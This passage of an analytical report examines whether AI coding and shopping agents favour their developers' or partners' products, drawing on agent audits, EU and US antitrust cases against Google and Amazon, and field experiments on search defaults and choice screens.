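The dates are less helpful for Bun. Anthropic bought it in December 2025, as Willison notes, and released Opus 4.6, the model Ong tested, early the next year. Much of that model's training data may still be older than the purchase. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, the two older models in Amplifying's first audit, came out before the purchase, so giving them the same JavaScript requests would provide a direct comparison.

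In that first audit, when the request was for a package manager, a job Bun can also do, the three Claude models together picked Bun in 20% of cases, behind pnpm (56%) and npm (23%), so Claude Code was evidently not choosing Bun wherever it could. Bun was already a core component of Claude Code before Anthropic bought it, so even a preference that predates the purchase could reflect Anthropic's own habits, passed on to the models through its code and practice tasks.

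The test cannot settle the Statsig case. Ong treats Statsig as an OpenAI company but gives no date for the deal and includes no earlier OpenAI model in the comparison. Ong also tested GPT-5.3 and Opus 4.6, which their developers have since replaced. The Realtime API was not acquired, so it has no purchase date to test.

### Dots and OpenAI's own hosting

In some products, the developer chooses the supplier before the model considers any alternatives. OpenAI launched Dots, a set of always-on agents with their own cloud computers, on 29 September 2026 (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*). When Amplifying asked Dots to build an application, Dots published it through OpenAI's *ChatGPT Sites*, a service for making and sharing websites and apps.

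Sites runs on Cloudflare's technology and comes with a database and file storage. According to Amplifying, Dots uses Sites by default instead of outside services. That leaves Neon, Vercel and Amazon little to compete for in such a project, while Cloudflare gains as OpenAI's supplier.

Amplifying gave the same request to Muse, Meta's agent for consumers. Muse built servers, databases and login systems with four sets of tools, but failed to make the apps properly available to the public. This is a point in favour of OpenAI's approach, which gives users a working website without making them open accounts at several companies.

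Dots is the clearest match between an agent's picks and its developer's business, but it is weak evidence of bias in the model because the product makes Sites the easy option. To learn what the model itself prefers, a tester would have to give it Sites and several rival hosts that are equally simple to connect to. Codex picked Cloudflare Workers in 49% of Ong's edge-computing tests in March, six months before Dots existed, so Dots didn't create that preference. These tests can't show whether OpenAI and Cloudflare already had a commercial relationship that affected it.

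The default could soon affect many more projects. Dots was at first only for subscribers to ChatGPT's Pro plan. On 2 December, OpenAI extended it to the cheaper Plus plan at no extra cost, according to Ortiz (2026) in *Dots opens up*.

### Suppliers' efforts to be picked

Both auditing firms earn money from suppliers who want agents to pick them. Armature says its study is part of its work on influencing agents' choices. Amplifying sells two products. One measures when agents choose a client's tool and what they choose instead, and comes with advice on what to improve. With the other, Amplifying reruns the same task after the client changes its documentation, skills or software, to see whether the result improves.

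The two firms therefore benefit if suppliers believe that agents' choices matter and that money can change them. This is a reason to be cautious about the firms' language, such as Amplifying's description of Claude Code as a "new gatekeeper", and about which results they choose to publish. The incentive doesn't make their counts wrong, and both firms have published material that lets outsiders check the counts.

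Ong ranks the methods open to suppliers by speed. A company can add an instruction file to a popular project template within days, and every project copied from it then carries the instruction. Connectors and documentation written for agents take weeks. Stripe and Supabase, for example, publish documentation in forms that models can read easily. Getting into the training data through public code and tutorials takes months or years. Getting into a model developer's own recommendations takes months, and Ong considers it realistic only for large companies.

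Some of this work helps users. An agent that reads accurate documentation makes fewer mistakes, and a supplier that writes it has earned some advantage. But a programmer who copies a template may never learn that an instruction in it has excluded other suppliers.

There is little public evidence on how well these methods work. Ong cites an engineer at the car marketplace Cars24 who said that a good instruction file had cut wrong suggestions about software architecture by about 70%. That is one person's estimate, and it concerns how well agents follow a company's own design rather than how they choose between suppliers. Amplifying's before-and-after tests for clients would be more informative, but Ong describes the benchmarks for individual companies as private, so suppliers may come to know more about how to influence an agent than its users do.

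### Shopping questions to ChatGPT and Gemini

The Autorité de la concurrence ran its own audit of shopping advice from ChatGPT and Gemini between 20 and 30 May 2026. It asked them 350 questions that showed an intention to buy, covering electronics, household appliances, transport and hotels. For electronics and household appliances, it added 200 follow-up questions asking for offers and prices at French retailers. A model wrote the questions and the authority's staff reviewed them.

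The authority recorded which websites each agent consulted. For ChatGPT, it could also record which ones the answer cited. The table shows the counts for some of the most used sites.

| Site | Type of question | Consulted | Cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | First question | 306 | 2 |
| Wikipedia | First question | 112 | 7 |
| TechRadar | First question | 80 | 27 |
| Reddit | Follow-up | 171 | 0 |
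| Darty | Follow-up | 68 | 52 |
| Boulanger | Follow-up | 47 | 42 |

ChatGPT consulted Reddit far more than any other source but almost never cited it. It usually cited retailers such as Darty and Boulanger when it consulted them. A shopper who checks the links would therefore see the shops but not the forum posts that may have influenced the choice of product. A seller could exploit this by planting favourable posts on Reddit.

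However, ChatGPT may have opened Reddit without using anything it found there. To measure Reddit's influence, a tester could block the site and see whether the recommendations change.

The counts are a better guide than the authority's published percentages, which trade publications such as PPC Land have repeated. For ChatGPT, the authority seems to have divided all consultations by 350 and all citations by 200, regardless of the round of questions they came from. It therefore gives Reddit's share of consultations in the follow-up round as 49%. If each question counts once, the share is 171 out of 200, or about 86%.

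Gemini consulted YouTube, which Google owns, more than any other site for first questions (68 times, against 30 for ChatGPT). This could be self-preferencing, but YouTube also has many product reviews, and Gemini hardly used it in the follow-up round. In that round, it consulted the price comparison site Idealo for 174 of the 200 questions and the retailer Cdiscount for 125. No other Google service was among its ten most consulted sites in either round.

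Part of the difference between the agents comes from how they search. ChatGPT often translated French questions into English before searching, which brought up more British and American sites. It nearly always ran four searches, while Gemini averaged 2.8 for first questions and more than six for follow-ups. A French retailer's chance of appearing therefore depends partly on which agent the shopper uses and on a translation the shopper doesn't see.

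The authority says its results have no statistical significance and cannot count as formal findings. It used the programming interfaces of ChatGPT and Gemini, which may behave differently from the public apps. It notes that Gemini's website seems to include more Google services than the interface does, so the experiment might understate how much Gemini favours Google. The experiment also tracked websites rather than recommended products, so it cannot show whether any manufacturer or seller gained.

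The method may also soon be out of date, because the authority expects shopping agents to draw on product catalogues through direct connections instead of searching the web. Ortiz reports that ChatGPT Plus subscribers in the United States can now approve and complete purchases inside ChatGPT. Meta plans to fund Muse by taking a cut of transactions, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). That could give Meta a reason to prefer sellers who pay it a larger cut, so an audit of Muse would need to record the seller and the price as well as the sources.

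### Evidence from real projects and purchases

Little field data exists on what agents install in real projects. The closest evidence is Twist and Zhang's study of agents' proposed changes to public projects. Only about 350 of those proposals added a new library, a small sample for detecting preferences, and the study has no matched group of human programmers for comparison. Estimates of how many changes Claude Code or Codex has signed show how widely people use the agents, but not which suppliers the agents chose.

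Claude Code picked Vercel for every JavaScript project in Amplifying's first audit. But according to The Information's *Why Coding Agents Are Choosing Vercel as Often as Humans Do*, agents in practice choose it about as often as people do. If so, Vercel's lead in the audit may partly reflect the requests and new projects Amplifying used, and agents may not be changing Vercel's market share much.

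Package downloads are hard to interpret as a measure of agents' choices. Automated systems download the same package again whenever they test a program, so one project's decision to use a package can produce thousands of downloads. The figures also don't show whether a person or an agent made that decision.

Model updates offer a better test because many users get the new model within a few days, while the suppliers' products stay the same. Researchers could count which libraries agents add to new public projects just before and after an update, and compare them with what human programmers add in the same weeks. If Claude Code's switch from Prisma to Drizzle carried over into real use, additions of Drizzle should jump in projects where Claude Code signs the changes, but not in others.

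Shopping agents were still little used in the first half of 2026. A May scan of more than 3 million websites, cited by PPC Land, found only 26 using Google's new standard for letting agents shop. Walmart's early trial of checkout inside ChatGPT reportedly turned only a third as many visitors into buyers as ordinary links to its website did.

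## Competition cases and marketplace data on self-preferencing

AI agents are too new for there to be much field data on them, but Google and Amazon have been choosing between their own products and other companies' for many years, Google in its search results and Amazon in its marketplace. Courts have examined those choices using traffic records and internal documents that outside testers of agents don't have. Economists have measured how much higher Amazon ranks its own brands than similar products, and whether this hurts buyers.

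### Google Shopping

Google has run a price comparison service since 2002. According to *Google Shopping v. Idealo*, a Wolters Kluwer legal commentary, Google has shown this service's results since 2013 in "Shopping Units", boxes with pictures and prices at the top of its general results page. Rival comparison sites appeared only as ordinary blue links. Google also subjected the rivals' links, but not its own boxes, to algorithms that pushed certain pages down the list, notably one called Panda.

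On 27 June 2017, the European Commission decided that Google had abused a dominant position in 13 European countries and fined it €2,424,495,000. The Commission said that traffic to Google's comparison shopping service had grown 45-fold in the United Kingdom and 35-fold in Germany since the abuse began in each country. After Google demoted them, some rival sites had suddenly lost 85% of their traffic in the United Kingdom and up to 92% in Germany. These sudden losses are stronger evidence than Google's growth, because online shopping was growing anyway.

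The German site Idealo shows that a rival can lose business without being demoted. Google never applied Panda to Idealo, so its traffic didn't follow the general decline. It lost business mainly because shoppers clicked on Google's boxes instead.

In 2021, the EU's General Court upheld the fine but annulled the part of the decision about general search, because the Commission had not proved even a potential effect on competition in that market. The Court of Justice dismissed Google's final appeal on 10 September 2024.

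That judgment sets out what an authority must prove under Article 102 of the EU treaty, which allows a company to hold a dominant position but forbids it from abusing that position. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the fine of €2.4 billion* (2024) says that a dominant company that treats its own products better than its competitors' does not, as a general rule, depart from "competition on the merits". The authority must show that the company's conduct departed from such competition in the particular circumstances and was likely to harm competition. *Google Shopping*, a note by the law firm Stibbe, describes this as a case-by-case analysis of the conduct, the market and the effects on equally efficient rivals. Google's abuse consisted of both promoting its own service and demoting others.

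Google argued that its rivals were really complaining about being refused access to the boxes. Under the EU's *Bronner* test, such a refusal is an abuse only if rivals cannot do without the thing refused, the refusal could eliminate all competition, and the company has no objective justification. The court held that this strict test did not apply because the rivals already appeared on Google's results page, and the problem was the discriminatory terms on which they appeared.

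### Damages and the failed fix

After the decision, Google let rival comparison sites bid for places in its boxes. Courts in Berlin and Stockholm later found that this had not ended the abuse. A shopper who clicked on a product went straight to the merchant and usually didn't notice the comparison site that had supplied the offer. Wolters Kluwer's *Did Google's 2017 'fix' Actually Fix Anything?* reports that unpaid traffic to rival services stayed low after the change, while traffic through Google's display kept growing. Google declined to give the Stockholm court its traffic figures.

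The table shows the awards in three of the damages cases, using figures from Bloomberg Law's *Google Ordered to Pay €573 Million in German Shopping Suits* (2025) and the Swedish commentary.

| Claimant | Court and date | Award before interest | Sum claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idealo | Berlin, November 2025 | €374 million | €3.3 billion |
| Producto | Berlin, November 2025 | €89.7 million | €290 million |
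| PriceRunner (Klarna) | Stockholm, July 2026 | about €1.3 billion | about €5.8 billion |

To set damages, a court must estimate how much business the rival would have had if Google had behaved lawfully. The Berlin court took Idealo's traffic from before the abuse and assumed it would have grown as fast as online retail. According to SZA's *Wichtige Entwicklungen im deutschen Kartellrecht im 2. Halbjahr 2025* (2026), the court then estimated the lost revenue and subtracted costs. It refused to appoint an expert because it thought no expert could reliably say how Google would otherwise have designed its page. The Stockholm court rejected both sides' versions of what would have happened and made its own estimate. Idealo and Google have both appealed the Berlin ruling.

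The EU has since made self-preferencing easier to prosecute. The Digital Markets Act bans designated gatekeepers from ranking their own services more favourably than similar services from others, and the European Commission doesn't have to prove dominance or harm in each case. In *Case DMA.100193* (2026), dated 23 July, the Commission found that Google Search breaks this rule by favouring Google's own services for shopping, flights, trains, hotels, maps, translation, sports results and games. In *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*, Rijo (2026) puts the fine at €460 million and notes that the finding does not cover AI Overviews, the AI-written answers on Google's results page.

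### Amazon's Buy Box

When several sellers offer the same product on Amazon, the one in the Buy Box is the offer a shopper gets by default. The Buy Box is more like an agent's single pick than a page of search results is.

In December 2021, Italy's competition authority fined Amazon more than €1.1 billion for favouring sellers that used Amazon's own warehouses and delivery service. Only those sellers could easily get advantages, such as the Prime label, that helped them win the Buy Box. A year later, the European Commission closed its own case after Amazon made binding commitments to treat all sellers equally when choosing the Buy Box offer, and to show a second offer when one differed enough from the first in price or delivery.

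In the Italian case, Amazon favoured independent sellers that bought its logistics services. An agent's developer could have a similar commercial tie to suppliers that buy its advertising or use its checkout, and a test based only on ownership would miss it.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Amazon in September 2023, and 18 states and Puerto Rico are now part of the case. The central dispute is about prices. *Price Fixing* (Rhodes, 2026) reports the FTC's claim that since 2015 Amazon has removed a seller's offer from the Buy Box when it finds a lower price for the product outside Amazon. A seller that discounts a product on its own website can therefore lose the default position on Amazon. The FTC and the states say Amazon's pricing rules cost American consumers more than $11 billion a year. Amazon says the rules are about customer trust.

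If the FTC is right, a company that controls a default can influence prices well beyond its own store. An agent that many people shop through could put similar pressure on sellers, even if its developer sold no products.

The FTC also claimed that Amazon's search results favoured its own products over ones the company knew to be better. Judge John H. Chun let the FTC's case go ahead in 2024 but dismissed some of the states' claims, according to Fortune (2024). He is due to hear the case without a jury from 29 March 2027, although Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* reports a dispute over whether the trial can start then.

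A claim about what Amazon knew depends on internal records, which even an authority with legal powers can struggle to get. Law360's *Federal Trade Commission et al v. Amazon.com Inc* lists months of arguments over such evidence. In February 2026, the FTC asked the judge to assume that Amazon had used auto-deleting chats to hide evidence, which Amazon denies. In July, the judge ordered Amazon to hand over several documents it had claimed were privileged.

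### How highly Amazon ranks its own brands

Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023), in *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, used a browser extension to record what 184 frequent Amazon shoppers saw in 3,019 searches. Within the same search, Amazon's own brands appeared about six places higher than other products. Amazon's brands tended to be cheaper and to have more reviews, which explained some of the gap. After the researchers controlled for price, ratings, delivery, stock and how well the title matched the search, the gap was 3.8 places. A sponsored listing raised a product by 6.6 places.

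Farronato and colleagues marked 86 well-known brands, such as Duracell and Pampers, to check whether shoppers' preference for familiar names could explain the rankings. These brands had an advantage of less than one place, which was not statistically significant. However, the researchers could not see how often shoppers clicked on or bought each product, and Amazon could have good reason to use that information in its ranking.

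For *Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act*, Waldfogel (2024) ran 100 common searches every week on 22 national Amazon sites between mid-2023 and March 2024, collecting over 8 million usable listings. After controlling for price, ratings, Prime eligibility and sponsorship, he found that Amazon's products ranked 24 places higher than expected. Few of the 142 other common brands had an advantage that large. The 24-place gap is not comparable with the 3.8 places in the earlier study, because Waldfogel looked at about 150 results per search and had fewer controls.

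The EU designated Amazon as a gatekeeper in September 2023. About two months later, the ranking advantage of Amazon's products fell abruptly from about 30 places to about 20, while other brands' ranks did not change. Shoppers probably did not lose interest in Amazon's brands that suddenly, so the drop suggests that Amazon changed how it treated them. Most of the drop came from a change in which Amazon products appeared in the results, and individual products moved down by only about two places on average.

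Waldfogel's data do not show that the EU's decision caused the change, because the advantage also fell outside the EU and the FTC sued Amazon in the same month as the designation. Amazon reported in March 2024 that its ranking was unbiased and did not consider whether a product was its own.

### The outcome test

Controls can never cover everything that makes a product appealing. If Amazon's batteries have an advantage the researchers did not record, a fair ranking will look biased. *A Framework for Detection, Measurement, and Welfare Analysis of Platform Bias* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2024) describes a test that avoids this problem by looking at what happens after the ranking.

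Suppose a shop ranks books by how well it expects them to sell. Two books that it considers equally promising get similar ranks and should then sell about equally well. If the shop's own books regularly sell worse than other books at the same rank, it must have placed them higher than their expected sales justified. The researcher doesn't need to know why any book was appealing. The test fits the following equation to the data:

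*log of sales = effect of the rank + a × log of price + b × (1 if the shop owns the product, otherwise 0)*

A negative *b* means the shop's own products sell worse than other products at the same rank and price. Price is included because a shop may reasonably rank a more expensive book highly if it sells fewer copies but brings in as much money.

Reimers and Waldfogel applied the test to 76 days of 2022 promotions on the Kindle Daily Deal, a page where Amazon promotes about 50 ebooks a day in ranked order. Amazon's titles had an average rank of 17.5, compared with 26.5 for other publishers' titles. The estimate of *b* was −0.696, so Amazon's books sold about half as many copies as other publishers' books at the same rank and price (e^−0.696 ≈ 0.50). They calculate that without the bias, Amazon titles ranked second or lower would have been at the bottom of the page.

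The size of this result is uncertain because the researchers had to infer sales from Amazon's bestseller rankings. Amazon lends nearly all of its own titles through a subscription service, and the sales estimates may not separate loans from purchases properly. The test also assumes that a good position helps Amazon's books as much as it helps other books.

In simulations with a known bias, the outcome test gave the right answer 98% of the time, compared with 78% for the method that relies on controls. On real data from Amazon, the travel site Expedia and the music service Spotify, the two methods sometimes disagreed, so whether a company looks biased can depend on the method.

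### Applying the test to an agent's picks

When an agent picks only one supplier, a tester has no ranks to hold constant, and simply comparing the results of the agent's picks could mislead. If Gemini used Google Cloud mainly for difficult projects, those projects would fail more often than others even if Google Cloud was the best choice for each one.

A tester could get around this by using the variation between an agent's runs. The tester would look for projects in which Gemini picks Google in about half of its runs and Amazon in the other half. If Gemini picks on merit, its choices should split this evenly only when the two would serve about equally well. The tester would then have Gemini build each project once with each supplier and compare the results.

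Suppose that, over 200 such projects, 70% of the Google versions and 80% of the Amazon versions work, at the same cost. Gemini would be treating Google as if it were ten percentage points more reliable than it is. The test counts Gemini's skill with a supplier's product as part of that product's merit, which is reasonable because the user gets the code that Gemini writes. If the Google versions worked as often as the Amazon ones, that would be evidence that Gemini's preference is harmless to users, at least in close cases.

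The test would not show why the agent had a lower standard for one supplier. The tester would again need control models to distinguish popularity bias from a commercial tie.

The choice of outcome to measure also matters, because a program can pass its tests on the first day and still be expensive to run a year later. For shopping agents, the natural outcomes to measure are returns, complaints and repeat purchases. Merchants hold most of that data, and the agent's developer may see little of it unless the purchase goes through the agent.

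### When favouring helps the buyer

Supermarkets promote their own brands too, and few people object. These brands are often cheaper. In the searches Farronato and colleagues recorded, Amazon's own products cost about 30% less than similar ones. A shop that owns a product may also know more about its quality and deliver it faster.

The best evidence for this defence is a field experiment by Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2025), in *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice*. Their browser extension hid Amazon's brands from some shoppers, hid random products from others and left the pages of a third group unchanged. Shoppers who could not see Amazon's brands chose products with similar prices, ratings and delivery times but far fewer reviews. They did not search longer or turn to other retailers.

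The researchers then used these choices to estimate how much the shoppers valued each product. They calculated that removing Amazon's brands would reduce consumer surplus, the value buyers get beyond what they pay, by 5.4%, or $0.17 per search. About a tenth of that loss would come from other sellers raising their prices. They also simulated moving Amazon's brands down to the positions their features justified. This made buyers slightly worse off, because some shoppers particularly like those brands and benefit from finding them near the top.

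This is a serious objection to the idea that any favouring harms consumers. It also shows that we can't infer from a ranking advantage, like the one the 2023 study found, that correcting it would help buyers. But the experiment covered regular Amazon customers on desktop computers for about two months, and the calculations leave out new companies entering the market and changes in product quality. One of the researchers, Andrey Fradkin, joined Amazon in August 2025, after the team had finished the research.

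The Kindle result is compatible with the experiment. Ebooks differ from batteries and bin bags, and a ranking can reduce rival publishers' sales without much harm to the average reader. Competition authorities also care about longer-term harm. If rivals lose enough sales to a favoured product, they may stop improving their own or leave the market, and buyers would then have less choice.

Convenience is a similar defence for an agent such as OpenAI's Dots, which publishes applications through OpenAI's own hosting. But Amazon's shoppers could still scroll down and buy something else, and those in the experiment found substitutes without extra effort. Someone who accepts an agent's single pick may never see the product they would have preferred.

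### How the evidence and the law apply to agents

Google's rivals lost prominence but stayed on the page. When an agent names only one supplier, the others disappear, which is probably worse for them commercially. It could also make a legal complaint harder. The agent's developer might argue that omitting a supplier is a refusal of access, to which the strict *Bronner* test applies. The supplier could answer that the agent considers all products but compares them on unequal terms, which is much closer to what Google did. The *Google Shopping* judgment does not settle this question.

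The Commission could also point to specific algorithms that Google applied to its rivals and not to itself. A language model has no such written ranking rule, because its preferences come from billions of numerical weights. A system prompt that recommends the developer's own service, or a harness that uses it by default, is easier to inspect and amounts to a written rule. To examine preferences inside the model, an authority would need tests with control models and the developer's internal records.

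An agent's answers vary between runs, so one conversation proves little. If a rival complains that the agent never picks it, the developer may have plenty of logs in which the agent did. The evidence would have to show how often the agent picks the rival over many runs, compared with how often other models do. Frequent model updates make it harder to say when a bias began and ended, but they also create sudden changes like the one Waldfogel used to study Amazon.

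Damages would be harder to calculate in a case about coding agents than in Idealo's. The Berlin court could start from Idealo's traffic before the abuse, but a database company founded in 2026 has no sales from before coding agents were common. It would have to show what it would have earned if the agents had been unbiased.

The largest obstacle to a case under Article 102 is proving dominance, because a developer without a dominant position can favour its own products, however strongly, without breaching the article. Google's share of general search exceeded 90%, whereas ChatGPT had less than half of AI agent users worldwide in May 2026. For coding agents, an authority would first have to decide which products compete with each other.

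Google may be more exposed to a self-preferencing case than OpenAI or Anthropic, because an authority could argue that Google uses its dominance in search to promote its other services, as it did with Google Shopping. The Digital Markets Act does not require proof of dominance, but it applies only to services the European Commission has designated. The Commission's 2023 list for Google included Search, Android and Chrome, but no AI assistant.

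In *AI Antitrust*, Bologa (2026) reports US inquiries into the chip designer Arm and into Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The purchase raises a related worry, that Nvidia could steer programmers on the platform towards its own chips.

If no developer is dominant, competition may limit self-preferencing, as Reimers and Waldfogel suggest it does for ordinary retailers. A shopper who finds a store's own brand poor can go elsewhere. Agent users can switch too, but first they have to notice that a pick was poor. This is hard when the agent names only one supplier and the user, like the novice with the travel app, can't judge the alternatives.

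## Experiments on defaults and the contest to be the default agent

Competition between agents can restrain a biased one only if users are willing to switch from the agent chosen for them. Most of the evidence on this comes from web search. Google pays about $26 billion a year to be the default search engine, which a browser or phone uses unless its owner picks another. Regulators have tried for years to weaken such defaults and are now starting to deal with default AI agents.

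### Google users who tried Bing

*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment. The researchers recruited Americans from an online survey panel in spring 2024 and had them install a browser extension that recorded their searches. The results cover 1,461 people who used Chrome or Microsoft Edge on a computer and kept the extension for two months. Before the experiment, 96% of them mainly used Google. The researchers randomly assigned these Google users to four groups.

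| Group | What the researchers did | Bing's share of searches at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Explained how to change bookmarks | about 1% |
| Active choice | Asked which search engine they wanted and helped them set it | 2.5% |
| Switch bonus | Paid them to use Bing for 14 days, then had them choose | 22% |
| Default change | Paid them to use Bing for two days, then left them alone | about 40% |

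Having to choose a search engine made almost no difference, since only 1.2% of the active choice group switched to Bing. Trying Bing had a large effect, as 33% of those who switched for a $10 bonus kept it when they had to choose again two weeks later without payment. In an exit survey of people who stayed with Bing, 66% said it was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it.

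In the default change group, 81% accepted $10 to switch. Among them, Bing's share of searches fell to 66% after a week and 46% after two months. When the researchers asked those still using Bing why, 38% said they preferred it, while 42% had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort.

Many people cared little which search engine they used. A $1 bonus gave Bing 31% of searches during the two weeks, but even $25 left about a quarter with Google. For some participants, the extension also reversed the order of the results on each Bing page. These participants rated Bing lower, but its share fell by only 3.4 percentage points. That drop was not statistically significant, though the true drop could have been as large as nine points. If agent users are similar, a developer could let the quality of its agent's picks slip without losing many customers.

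### Inattention, unfamiliarity and quality

Allcott and colleagues used these results to estimate why Google's share is so large. In their model, some people never reconsider the default, and the rest compare the two search engines using what they believe about each:

*share of the non-default engine = (1 − φ) × S*

Here φ is the fraction of people who never reconsider, and S is the fraction of the rest who would switch. The researchers put φ at 34%, with a plausible range of 20% to 41%. They estimate that the effort of changing the setting hardly matters.

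The estimate of φ relies on the gap between the last two groups in the table. Both had tried Bing, but only the switch bonus group had to choose again afterwards. Part of the gap exists because more people accepted the two-day offer. Among those who accepted and used Bing as agreed, the final shares were closer, at roughly 46% and 35%.

The next table shows what the model predicts for desktop search in the United States. The last column is the change in consumer surplus.

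| Scenario | Google's share | Change per user per year |
|---|---|---|
| Actual market | 88.9% | – |
| Everyone chooses attentively | 89.1% | +$5.47 |
| Everyone knows how good both engines are | 79.7% | +$0.32 |
| Both of these | 75.8% | +$5.92 |
| Choice screen in Chrome | 87.6% | +$0.07 |
| Bing as the default everywhere | 50.1% | −$72.93 |
| Bing as the default for two weeks, then a choice | 74.1% | +$0.06 |
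| Google shares its search data with Bing | 88.9% | +$0.01 |

Most of Google's share reflects a real preference, but about 13 percentage points come from inattention and from people underestimating Bing. Ending inattention alone would not reduce Google's share, because inattention also keeps some Edge users on Bing. Ending both inattention and the underestimation of Bing would have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, because many Google users neither reconsider the default nor think well of Bing.

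If Bing were the default, the model predicts that 34% of Chrome users would stay with it because they never reconsider, and that 18% of the remaining 66% would prefer it once they had tried it. Bing would then have about 46% of Chrome users (0.34 + 0.66 × 0.18). The model predicts such a large loss to users because many of those Bing users would rather have Google.

The model treats getting used to Bing the same as learning that it is good. The distinction hardly affects the predicted market shares, but it matters to the case for intervening, because if people merely form habits, a forced trial creates a new habit without correcting a mistake. The participants were also younger and better educated than average, and the experiment excluded phones. Three of the five researchers had worked at Microsoft Research and another had consulted for Google.

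### Choice screens on phones

A choice screen makes the user pick from a list instead of accepting a preset option. *Competition and Defaults in Online Search* (Decarolis, Li and Paternollo, 2025) compared three attempts to reduce Google's dominance on Android phones. Google's share of searches fell by less than one percentage point in the European Economic Area and by more than ten points in both Russia and Turkey.

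An earlier version of the study, Decarolis, Li and Paternollo (2023), describes how the designs differed. In Russia, all Android users got a choice screen with Google, Mail.ru and the Russian search engine Yandex. In Europe, the screen appeared only when somebody set up a new phone. Instead of using a choice screen, Turkey's competition authority made Google change its contracts so that phone makers could negotiate a different default, and Yandex was willing to invest in winning that position.

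Vasquez Duque (2026) warns in *The Magical Number 2 Minus Two* that people have misread this research as proof that choice screens can greatly reduce a dominant company's share. The European result and the experiment by Allcott and colleagues suggest that choice screens usually don't.

Smaller companies can still gain a lot from choice screens. The Digital Markets Act has required browser choice screens on phones in the EU since March 2024. *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage* (Akesson, Amlani and colleagues, 2026) compared Firefox use in the 27 EU countries with use in 43 others. From the fifteenth month onward, Firefox had 113% more daily users on iPhones and 12% more on Android than it would have had without the rule.

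Apple showed the screen to existing iPhone users when they opened its Safari browser, while Android showed it mainly on new phones. This probably explains much of the difference. The researchers roughly estimate that the effect among Android users who saw the screen was between 33% and 68%. Two of the researchers work for Mozilla, which makes Firefox and supplied the data. The team had no figures for other browsers.

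Firefox averaged only about 870,000 daily iPhone users across the EU, so its user base could double without taking much from Safari, the market leader.

Making a rival easier to reach may also achieve nothing if people don't want it. *Is Competition Only One Click Away?* (Pape and Rossi, 2026) studied changes that the same law forced on the map links in Google's search results. People searched for Google Maps more often and kept using it about as much as before, and rival map services gained no measurable traffic.

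### The average default effect

Defaults also affect decisions beyond search engines and browsers. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 sets of results, covering 73,675 people, that compared people who had to opt in to something with people who had to opt out of it. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations, and for yes-or-no decisions the default raised uptake by about 27 percentage points.

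The effects varied widely. Forty-six results were positive and statistically significant, ten showed no clear effect, and two went in the opposite direction. About 98% of the variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. Defaults had larger effects when people were making consumer decisions and when they took the default as advice.

The average may be too high because journals tend to publish positive results. Jachimowicz and colleagues found no sign that this had inflated their figure. But Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed a larger collection of studies in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. For the category that includes defaults, their correction cut the average effect from 0.58 to 0.12 standard deviations, and the evidence was inconclusive on whether any average effect remained. They also found that effects varied,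 so some defaults may work well even if the typical one does little. The average is therefore a poor guide to what people will do with an agent.

### Two kinds of default in AI agents

When an agent proposes a supplier, the proposal works partly as a default, because the user gets that supplier just by agreeing. The agent itself can also be a default, if it comes with a phone, an office suite or a messaging app. None of the search and browser studies tested AI agents, but they are much closer to this second case, since they concern a similar product on the same devices.

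No one seems to have published a figure for how often programmers or shoppers reject an agent's pick. Armature used a simulated user, and most participants in the user study by Zhang and colleagues didn't notice that a service had been replaced, so they had no chance to reject the change.

Agents' picks may last longer than search defaults. An agent usually gives reasons for its choice, and defaults tend to be stronger when people take them as advice. Changing search engines takes a minute, whereas moving a live application to another database can take days and risks losing data. People may also underestimate an alternative they have never used, as most Google users underestimated Bing.

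On the other hand, a coding agent often asks for approval, which draws attention to the choice in a way that a preset search engine does not. A programmer may also have used several databases already. And if agents become good at moving an application from one supplier to another, a bad choice will become easier to correct.

Suppose that 30% of an agent's users would prefer a different database if they looked into it. If a third of users never look, only 20% will switch, and 10% will keep a database they would rather not have. The true numbers for agents could be very different.

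A model developer could measure this directly by having its agent propose one of two suppliers at random when it rates them about equally, then checking which one each project still uses three months later. If most projects keep whichever supplier the agent proposed, the agent has a great deal of power over the market. As in the search experiment, some users would have stayed because they came to like the product, and others because they never reconsidered.

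### The US remedy against Google

In August 2024, a US federal court ruled that Google had illegally monopolised web search. *Competition by Design* (Kandula, Cohney and Mayer, 2026) summarises the court's September 2025 remedy. Google may still pay to be the default, but each deal can last only a year, and it must share some of its search data with "qualified competitors". Google may also pay phone makers to install its Gemini AI app, but it cannot sign exclusive contracts for distributing the app, so phone makers can offer rival agents as well.

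The data sharing may achieve little. Allcott and colleagues estimate that Google's data would raise the share of Bing searches in which people click the top result from 23.5% to 24.8%, and most people would never notice because they don't use Bing. The researchers call this part of their work speculative. Bing also already has plenty of data, and a new company with hardly any might gain more.

Annual contracts give rivals a regular chance to bid for the default, but Google can afford to outbid most of them. Kandula and colleagues are testing how much the default matters on iPhones, and one of their tests uses a list that leaves Google out. They had not reported results by January 2026.

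Both sides have appealed. In July 2026, the enforcers asked the appeals court to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* reports that the states want a ban on paying for default placement, arguing that Google would otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults" with the proceeds of its past conduct. Google replies that it won its position legally, by competing on the merits, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*. The Justice Department and Google have jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

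### Agents built into other products

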